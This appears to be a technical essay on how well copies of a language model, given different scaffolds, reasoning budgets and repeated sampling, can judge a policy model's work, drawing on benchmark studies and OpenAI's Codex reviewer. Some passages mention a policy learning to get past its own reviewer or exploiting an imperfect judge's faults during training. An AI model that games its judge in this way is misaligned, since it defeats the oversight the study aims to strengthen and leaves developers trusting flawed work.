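"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures a technique's gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveys had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but took about 10 times as much compute to run. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming problems, and took about 80 times as much compute to run.

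Many of these figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues obtained them from published results in which an enhanced model beat a larger model without the enhancement. Some of the techniques, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, also change the weights. The figures describe models from 2023, and current models are unlikely to show the same gains because they often reason at length by default.

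Suppose a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations and a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at fixing software bugs. With the scaffold, the policy fixes bugs as well as a bare model trained with 10²⁷ operations would. A bare copy acting as the judge has the same weights, but relative to the policy it performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If the judge has a lighter scaffold with a gain of 4 on the same task, the gap in equivalent training compute falls to a factor of 10/4, or 2.5.

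The factor of ten applies to fixing bugs. It may be much smaller when the judge only has to recognise a bad fix, because of the generation-verification gap. But the measure sometimes understates the problem, because training cannot supply information that a judge never receives. A bare model, however large, cannot know the result of a test that ran five minutes ago. Anthropic gives the similar example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

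### Giving the judge a scaffold too

One obvious solution is to run the judge in the policy's scaffold. This raises r′, n′ and T′, and it should work well when judging involves much the same activities as producing. For example, a code reviewer that opens the surrounding files and runs the tests is using the coding agent's tools for their usual purpose. A judge can also redo the whole task and compare answers, and then whatever helped the policy should help the judge.

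But a scaffold that raises f need not raise g. To grade the reports its research system wrote, Anthropic tried several judges, each for a different component. A single call to one model, with one prompt covering accuracy, citations, completeness and other criteria, was more consistent and agreed better with people, though agreement with people is an imperfect test because people miss errors too. Anthropic chose the single call for judging even though using many agents had produced a 90.2% gain in doing the research. In later work on building applications, Anthropic paired a generator agent with an evaluator agent. The evaluator graded reliably only after an engineer had developed criteria that made subjective judgements gradable.

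Capability also depends on how the task is structured. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations and found that coordination between agents lowers performance when it does not fit the task. *PACE* cites a study in which using several agents helped with financial research, where the parts can run in parallel, but hurt on software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the last. Reviewing a code change can likewise be easier to divide than writing one. Several reviewers can look for separate bugs at once, as in Anthropic's code review product, but several authors would get in each other's way. The best scaffold for a judge may therefore be more elaborate or simpler than the policy's.

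Models can also adapt to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A model trained mainly to produce work in one scaffold may therefore lose some of its ability when it judges in an unfamiliar one. METR saw a milder version of this when GPT-5, running in Codex without a user, ended many tasks by offering further help.

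Some scaffolds that help a model produce work already include a judge. In Triframe, a METR scaffold, several subagents propose actions, others rate them, and only the highest-rated action is carried out. If a copy of the same model without the scaffold then rates the finished work, it may largely repeat a check that each step has already passed.

Copying the scaffold also doesn't give the judge the policy's memory. A judge in the Provider Adapter harness could keep its own reasoning between requests, but it would start without the policy's. ARC Prize preserved Astra's reasoning between requests without being able to read it, so an outside judge could have the same weights, tools, budget and harness as the policy and still not know why the policy made a particular move. To match c′ to c, the developer has to keep a readable record of the run, and the judge has to use tokens to read it.

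## Judging with less reasoning than the policy used

The most direct mismatch between a policy and its judge is in how long each reasons. A policy might write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it settles on a proof, while a judge with the same weights reads the finished proof and gives a verdict after 2,000. How much this reduces the judge's accuracy depends on how it would have used the other 48,000 tokens.

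A judge that writes no reasoning has to go straight from the problem and solution to a verdict. If it can reason first, it can redo a calculation, look for a case that the solution missed, or drop a mistaken objection. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge checking a program that splits a list of numbers into three parts. The judge worked out what the loops did, suspected a mistake in one of the program's calculations, and searched for splits that the program might miss. It would have raised a false alarm if it had stopped there, but it went back to the problem statement and decided that the program was right.

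### Longer thought and more votes

A developer can give a judge more compute in two ways. *Sequential scaling* lets the judge reason for longer, so each token can build on the ones before it. *Parallel scaling* runs the judge several times from the start and combines the verdicts, usually by majority vote.

The two can have very different effects. Suppose a single verdict catches a certain flaw with probability q, and the developer collects N independent verdicts. Then

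P(the majority catches it) = Σ C(N, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

If a single verdict has a 70% chance of catching a flaw, a majority vote over 15 independent verdicts raises that chance to 95%, but it lowers a 30% chance to 5%. Voting therefore makes a judge more reliable on flaws it usually notices and even less likely to catch those it usually misses. Longer reasoning can raise the chance that a single verdict catches the flaw. Voting probably changes less in practice than these figures imply, because one model's verdicts come from the same weights and the same text, so they aren't independent.

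### Checking every step

Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models as judges, without special training, on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions written by 12 language models. The judge has to find the first step that contains an error, or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it both locates errors in flawed solutions and reports no error in correct ones.

One study compared four ways of using the same judge. The judge read the whole solution once, or read it eight times and took a majority vote. It also judged each step in a separate call, with the earlier steps in view, both with and without voting. The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so eight full readings take about as much compute as one call per step.

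| Judge | One reading | Eight readings, majority vote | One call per step | One call per step, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The best earlier judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. It is a *process reward model*, trained to score each step directly without writing any reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model beat it by 4.5 points with less than half as many parameters, but only by combining both methods, which takes about 60 calls per solution if each step gets eight votes. With one call per step and no voting, the two strongest 32B judges were only slightly ahead of the process reward model.

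Kim and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens it writes. This is true of the averages but not of every dataset. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four sources of problems, the 32B DeepSeek judge fell from 83.9 to 80.3 when it checked each step separately. Extra calls did not always make up for differences in training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers did not train to reason at length, rose from 45.0 to 60.0 with one call per step, still far below the same-size DeepSeek model's score in one reading. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in one reading, above every entry in the table.

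Checking a solution step by step makes a judge stricter. In a separate experiment, judges that did this were more often right when they accepted a solution than judges that assessed it as a whole, but they also rejected more solutions whose final answer was correct. Kim and colleagues examined 90 of those rejections by hand and found a real error in the flagged step in 44.4% of them. In these cases, the policy had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

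One of their smaller experiments used a copy of the policy as the judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote eight answers to each problem, judged them both as a whole and step by step, and picked one. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it solved 50.0% of problems with a single answer and between 66.7% and 73.3% when it chose among eight. A perfect judge would have reached 83.3%. On the easier AMC 2023, judging raised the score from 85.5% to between 88.0% and 89.2%, out of a possible 92.8%. This suggests that a copy that reasons at length about each answer can add information, although AIME has only 30 problems, and the gap between 66.7% and 73.3% is two problems.

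The experiment also varied whether the copy, when judging the answer as a whole, read the policy's full chain of thought or only the short write-up that follows it. Reading the full chain of thought worked better on AIME, while reading only the write-up worked better on AMC. At least for competition maths, a judge may not need to read the policy's full reasoning if it does enough reasoning of its own.

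### Low and high effort on olympiad proofs

ProcessBench has become fairly easy for strong judges, and many of its solutions come from weak models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or followed from an earlier mistake.

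The main score is the balanced F1. If a is the share of correct steps that the judge passes and b is the share of wrong steps that it catches, then

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here, a is one minus the false alarm rate and b is one minus the false acceptance rate. A judge that approves everything scores 0 out of 100, and one that flips a coin scores 50.

Pandit and colleagues ran three judges at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the score of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.46 to 74.64, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.69 to 70.93. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% in relative terms, to 85.83. gpt-oss-20B at high effort beat gpt-oss-120B at low effort by more than nine points, with about a sixth of the parameters. A copy of the policy with a small reasoning budget may well be a worse judge than a much smaller model that reasons for longer.

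The scores of gpt-oss-120B at high effort imply that it passed about 95% of the correct steps and caught about 62% of the wrong ones. If it passed the same share of correct steps at low effort, it caught only about 45% of the wrong ones.

Pandit and colleagues tested parallel scaling by collecting 32 low-effort judgements of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, drawing between 4 and 16 of them at a time, and taking a majority vote on the label of each step. The score barely changed as the number of votes grew, and it stayed far below that of a single high-effort judgement. They suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so combining several rushed readings can't replace a careful one.

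The voting rule probably matters too. The weaker judges in *Hard2Verify* failed mainly by approving nearly every step. If a low-effort judge usually misses a flaw, a majority vote will miss it almost every time. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against sampling many critiques and following up any flaw that appears in at least one of them. That method would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

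Kim and colleagues did gain from voting, but the two results differ less than they seem to. Voting over eight full readings added only 2.3 points for the two strongest judges in their table. The large gain, 20.6 points, was for QwQ-32B-Preview, whose single readings were much worse than its successor's. Voting seems to help most when a judge makes erratic mistakes. Kim and colleagues' judges also reasoned at length before each vote.

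Another way to make a judge look more closely is to have it label every step instead of asking only for the first error, but a more thorough procedure helps only a judge that can carry it out. In *Hard2Verify*, labeling every step raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.72 to 75.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.46 to 62.78. It lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.18 to 33.55, and results for other models were mixed.

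Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three policies judge its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the human experts on exactly the steps that were written correctly, making the two shares equal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps no matter which model wrote them, though only 4 of its own 72 solutions were entirely correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. These judges ran at their highest reasoning setting, so a short reasoning budget does not explain the errors they missed.

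### OpenAI's code reviewer on a small budget

The most relevant study of a deployed judge is Trębacz and colleagues' test of the Codex reviewer, which shares its underlying model with the coding agent. They expected review to need fewer tokens than coding, because the agent may have to search widely for a correct change, while a reviewer can reject a bad one with a few well-chosen checks.

To measure this, they collected issues that an earlier review model had flagged in code at OpenAI and that people had confirmed were real. They then gave GPT-5.1-Codex different reasoning budgets and counted how many it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious issues. A larger budget mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced false alarms.

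However, at every budget, the reviewer's recall (the share of known issues it found) was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. One plausible reason is that Codex has already run tests and removed the obvious bugs. Another is that a reviewer with the same weights as the author tends to miss the same bugs. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a test set of human-written code would make a short review look safer than it is for the policy's own work.

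The test also contains only issues that people had already identified, a limit that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. If the reviewer uses a larger budget to find a new bug, it gets no credit, and someone still has to check whether the finding is right. Extra reasoning is therefore probably more valuable than the recall curves suggest. The issues also came from an earlier reviewer, so bugs that reviewers tend to miss are likely to be underrepresented. A reviewer that recovers most of this set may not have found most of the bugs in the code.

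In deployment, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues treat this comparison as a rough check on whether the model is learning to get past its own reviewer, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. The figures are some reassurance about the quality of the comments, but they are much weaker evidence about missed bugs, because the reviewer leaves no comment on a bug it overlooks.

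Some failures that look like too little reasoning are caused by missing information. When GPT-5 saw only the lines that a pull request changed, it made many useful comments but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and OpenAI's dedicated training improved the results again. If a change calls a function defined in another file, a reviewer who sees only the changed lines can only guess what the function does, even with a lot of reasoning, while a reviewer with access to the repository can read it.

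How far a developer can cut the budget also depends on whether the check is used in training or deployment. Trębacz and colleagues want checks during training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms, but for deployed reviews they would rather miss some mistakes than raise false alarms. Since extra budget mostly reduced false alarms, a short check may be easier to justify in training, at least if its recall on the policy's current code is still high.

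### When a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's accuracy depends on the policy and the problem. They used 15 models as both policies and judges, on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 academic knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Each problem had a known answer, which the judges did not see.

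The strength of the policy mostly affected the judge's false acceptance rate. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in the rest of the solution looks wrong.

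A simple calculation shows how little such a judge may add. Suppose the weaker policy is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and that the judge passes 90% of correct solutions from both. With the false acceptance rates above, the share of wrong solutions among those that the judge accepts is

- weaker policy: (0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 26%, down from 50% without a judge
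- stronger policy: (0.2 × 0.83) / (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 19%, down from 20% without a judge

The stronger policy's accepted work is still more reliable, but almost none of that reliability comes from the judge. With strong policies, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the larger GPT-4o as the judge brought little extra benefit.

Most of these judges did not reason at length, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The longer reasoning helped them somewhat to detect errors on easier problems, but they too caught fewer errors as the policies became stronger.

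This matters for copies because more reasoning makes a policy stronger even when its weights stay the same. If the policy thinks for longer and the judge does not, the judge will probably face fewer errors, and those errors will be harder to see. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, so their results do not measure this effect directly. The faster drop in recall on Codex-written code is closer to direct evidence of it.

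### Questions the judge cannot answer

As problems got harder, the judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected correct solutions more often, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues traced the increase in false rejections to judges often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, because a judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. On the hard maths problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

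This method can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. When the policy is also wrong, the two agree about half the time, so the judge rejects only about half of the wrong answers. Its average accuracy over correct and wrong answers is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, while a coin flip would get 50%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on hard reasoning problems with few options, but not in maths, where two wrong answers rarely match.

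Being able to solve a problem helps a judge most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving accuracy (the correlation was above 0.9). On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their judging accuracy still differed by about ten points. A judge can know the right answer and still miss the flaw in an argument for a wrong one.

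*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studies how much judges depend on their own answers, using questions that include a new set on business and finance. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that a judge's performance changes significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, people annotated 1,200 model responses, and judges agreed with these annotators much more often when given a good human-written answer to compare against. A reference answer gives the judge a conclusion it could not reach alone, but someone has to write it, which is hard to arrange for work that no person has done yet.

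When the judge is a copy of the policy with a smaller reasoning budget, the developer partly decides which questions it can answer by setting that budget. The policy may solve a problem with 50,000 tokens that the same model cannot solve with 2,000. The judge then grades an answer to a problem it could have solved with a larger budget. Restoring the budget would help, but agreement between two runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent reference, because both runs can make the same mistake.

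Law provides an example outside maths and code. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes three models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. The grader may have lacked legal knowledge, reasoned too little or applied the marking standards differently, and the comparison does not show which. More reasoning would fix the second problem but might not fix the others.

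A developer can measure a weak judge's errors on a small sample and correct for them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such corrections can at most halve the number of human-checked answers needed. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 checked answers to estimate a model's score would still need at least 500, and the reduction in the paper's experiments was smaller. The theorem concerns a model's overall score, and even a perfect estimate of how often the judge is wrong would not show which of its verdicts to distrust.

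### When a short check is enough

A short check is often enough to reject a policy's output. If a judge finds a false step in a proof, or an input that crashes a program, the developer can confirm that one flaw without repeating the rest of the work. Trębacz and colleagues have this case in mind when they say that verification can take less work than generation. A short check is most useful when the policy still makes mistakes that are easy to spot, and when people or automatic tests can easily rule out false alarms.

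Accepting an answer after a short check is much riskier, because the judge may have stopped before reaching an error. The risk is greatest when the policy needed long reasoning to get the answer, since the judge may be unable to solve the problem on its budget and any remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

Developers can test how much reasoning their judge needs by running it at several reasoning budgets on the policy's recent work and plotting the share of known flaws it finds at each. If that share levels off well below the policy's budget, a shorter check is probably adequate for flaws of that kind. People should also check any new findings that appear only at the largest budgets. Developers should repeat the test when the policy starts to reason for longer, even if its weights haven't changed.

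## When the policy picks its answer from many attempts

A policy can attempt the same problem many times and submit one of the results, instead of reasoning for longer. This technique, *repeated sampling*, works because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so each attempt can turn out differently. More attempts give the policy more chances to be right, but also more chances to produce a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

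### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that n attempts include a success is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem on maths, programming and formal proof tasks. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts, from one to 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with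 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The Pythia models were an exception, solving none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage grows more slowly than a model's average success rate would suggest, because some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates only 61% from the model's success rates on individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

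High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

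Majority voting levels off because it never chooses a right answer that is rare. On some problems, only one attempt in 10,000 is right, as Brown (2025) points out in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), coverage is limited by whether the model can ever produce the right answer, while a majority vote is limited by whether the model's most common answer is right. A judge that reads each attempt could in principle find the rare right one, but the reward model did not.

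Some of these rare answers may be lucky guesses, since the maths benchmarks check only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found that more than 90% of it was valid, so a good judge would often have sound reasoning to recognise. They did not report a similar check for MATH. There, the small model Pythia-160M answered 0.27% of problems correctly with one attempt and 57% correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the higher figure probably includes many guesses.

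Selection can work better when the policy can run code. Brown's thesis describes a system that fixes software issues without access to the tests used for grading. It writes its own tests, uses them to vote on the candidate fixes, and then has a model choose among the top candidates. With ten candidates, this recovered more than half of the gap between a single attempt and full coverage.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

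Suppose a judge passes right answers at a rate t and has a false acceptance rate of f. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability st, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − s)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

st / (st + (1 − s)f)

Suppose a fairly good judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. If 10% of the policy's attempts succeed, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If only 1% succeed, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. The share falls, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases, because the policy produces many more wrong answers for every right one on the harder problem.

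Sampling until an answer passes does not raise this share. Every new attempt has the same chances as the last, so the first accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other accepted answer. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a policy that makes n attempts, submits one of the accepted answers at random, and submits nothing if none passes. Writing a for the chance that an attempt passes, st + (1 − s)f, the chance of submitting a right answer is

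(st / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The table applies the formula to a problem with s = 0.01.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance of submitting a right answer | Chance of submitting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 38% |
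| 100 | 63% | 15% | 84% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 15% | 85% |

Going from one attempt to 100 makes the policy about 17 times as likely to submit a right answer. A benchmark that counts only right answers would record this as a large improvement. But a developer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one is much worse off, because the policy now submits a wrong answer 84% of the time instead of 5%.

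A judge that sees only the submitted answer cannot tell whether it is in the 67% case or the 15% case, but a record of all the attempts would help. With these error rates, 13.5% of attempts pass when s is 0.1, and 5.85% pass when s is 0.01. A developer who knows t and f can therefore estimate the success rate from the acceptance rate:

s = (a − f) / (t − f)

If the acceptance rate is barely above f, most accepted answers are probably wrong. This estimate is rough because f varies from problem to problem, but it uses attempts the policy has already made.

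A developer can also make the judge stricter. Rejecting a right answer does little harm when the policy can try again, so a lower t is acceptable if f falls by a larger factor. Suppose s = 0.01 and a stricter setting lowers t to 0.3 and f to 0.005. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 15% to 38%, but the average number of attempts needed to get one accepted rises from 17 to about 126. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues with an analysis of this trade-off between accuracy and compute.

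### Checks with shared blind spots

Adding a second check can help. Each independent check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, which is 18 here. With s = 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. Passing one check raises them to 18 to 99, or a 15% chance that the answer is right. Passing two raises them to 324 to 99, or 77%, and passing three raises the chance to 98%.

These figures require the checks to make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 2% of wrong answers fool every check. Even if right answers always pass and the checks catch all other errors, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed

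0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

No number of checks can raise it above that. Han (2026) proves a general version of this limit in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. If each check still has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and its other mistakes are independent, two checks give 28% instead of 77%. A third check lowers the figure to 27%, because it rejects a tenth of the remaining right answers and there are few catchable errors left to remove.

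According to Han, this happens because the wrong answers that survive several checks are mostly ones that fool this kind of check. The effect can be large even when the checks have no complete blind spots. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that survive five checks would be right. The true figure is 95.3%, so assuming independence understates the failure rate about twentyfold. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how much real judges' mistakes overlap.

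Judges' mistakes seem to overlap a lot. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests panels of judges, mainly on ambiguous questions about how one sentence relates to another. According to Han's summary, nine judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes. The overlap may be greater when a model checks its own work. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

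Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised a judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation but not bias. Majority voting can even make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar proves that, with unlimited attempts, this happens exactly when voting raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges in Iyengar's tests met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

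When one copy of the model has already chosen among the policy's attempts, a second copy that reviews the chosen attempt is like one of Han's later checks. The second copy will probably add much more if it has new evidence, such as the result of a test that the first copy did not run. Han likewise recommends using a different model family, a tool or another source of evidence rather than adding more checks of the same kind.

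### The ceiling on resampling code

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values, are the usual check on repeated attempts at code. They sometimes accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same fix. Of the 122 problems in their contest set that came with Python 3 solutions, 35 had tests that rejected some of the supposedly correct solutions.

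In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much such mistakes limit a weak model that samples until its code passes. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests were the judge, and much larger sets of hidden tests determined whether the code was correct. For example, one task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

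Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For some of the weaker models, even an accepted solution was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not match GPT-4o however many times they resampled. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a formal proof checker, does not impose this limit.

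Stroebl and colleagues also found that later accepted solutions were less reliable than earlier ones. In the formula, the share stays the same however many attempts come first, because the formula applies to one problem at a time. Across a set of problems, the easy ones drop out early, so more of the later accepted solutions are for hard ones. In the paper's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. If the first two attempts fail the tests, the problem is almost certainly hard, and a solution that passes on the third is right only 42% of the time.

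The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free compute. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task at all. The models are old and the tasks are short functions, so these limits may not carry over to current coding agents. Reliability also fell much more slowly for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

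Iyengar later confirms the ceiling, extends the analysis to programming contests, and replicates a rise in f as the policy gets stronger. As with Zhou and colleagues' maths solutions, a strong model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, because fewer of its answers are wrong in the first place. For judges that give scores, Iyengar traces the rise to the threshold for acceptance, which suggests that developers should recalibrate that threshold when the policy changes.

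### Submitting the highest score

In best-of-n, the scaffold submits the attempt with the highest score, so the ceiling is different. Iyengar shows that, as n grows, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches the share of right answers *among those with the top scores*, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. A judge that is accurate on most attempts can still do badly here if it overrates a few wrong answers so much that they get the highest scores.

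In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) produced this failure in a small experiment. The task was to find a four-step arithmetic program that turned given inputs into given outputs. One selector ran every candidate program, and the other, a simple learned model, scored each program on its surface features. With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by the first selector matched 83% of the outputs on average. The learned model's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, matching only 10% at 2,048, even though its scores for them kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, its choices levelled off instead of getting worse.

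They also tested real language-model judges on HumanEval and MBPP. The weaker judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one stayed much more reliable. Prompting a model to write code that would deceive the judge did not raise the code's scores, but selecting from ordinary attempts still found programs that the judge greatly overrated. So a policy can benefit from its judge's mistakes without trying to. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect judge may also teach the policy to exploit the judge's faults.

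### Combining many weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system intended to build a good selector from many unreliable verifiers. It converts scores from 33 openly available reward models and language-model judges into accept or reject votes, discards the least reliable verifiers, and gives the others different weights.

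The weights follow the same logic as the odds calculation above. If verifier i has acceptance rates tᵢ and fᵢ, a vote to accept multiplies the odds by tᵢ/fᵢ, and a vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ). Measuring these rates directly would take many labelled answers, so Weaver infers them from how often the verifiers agree. If p is the overall share of right answers and two verifiers make independent mistakes, then

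P(both accept) = p tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢfⱼ

Weaver estimates the rates by fitting equations like this one for every pair of verifiers. It needs labels only to estimate p, and uses labels for 1% of the questions, or about five to ten.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer each question 100 times. The last column of the table shows results for a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever the attempts include one.

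| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

In tests with growing numbers of attempts, Weaver beat the alternative selection methods by 18.3% on average. It also slightly outscored a single attempt by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which averaged 86.7%. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer.

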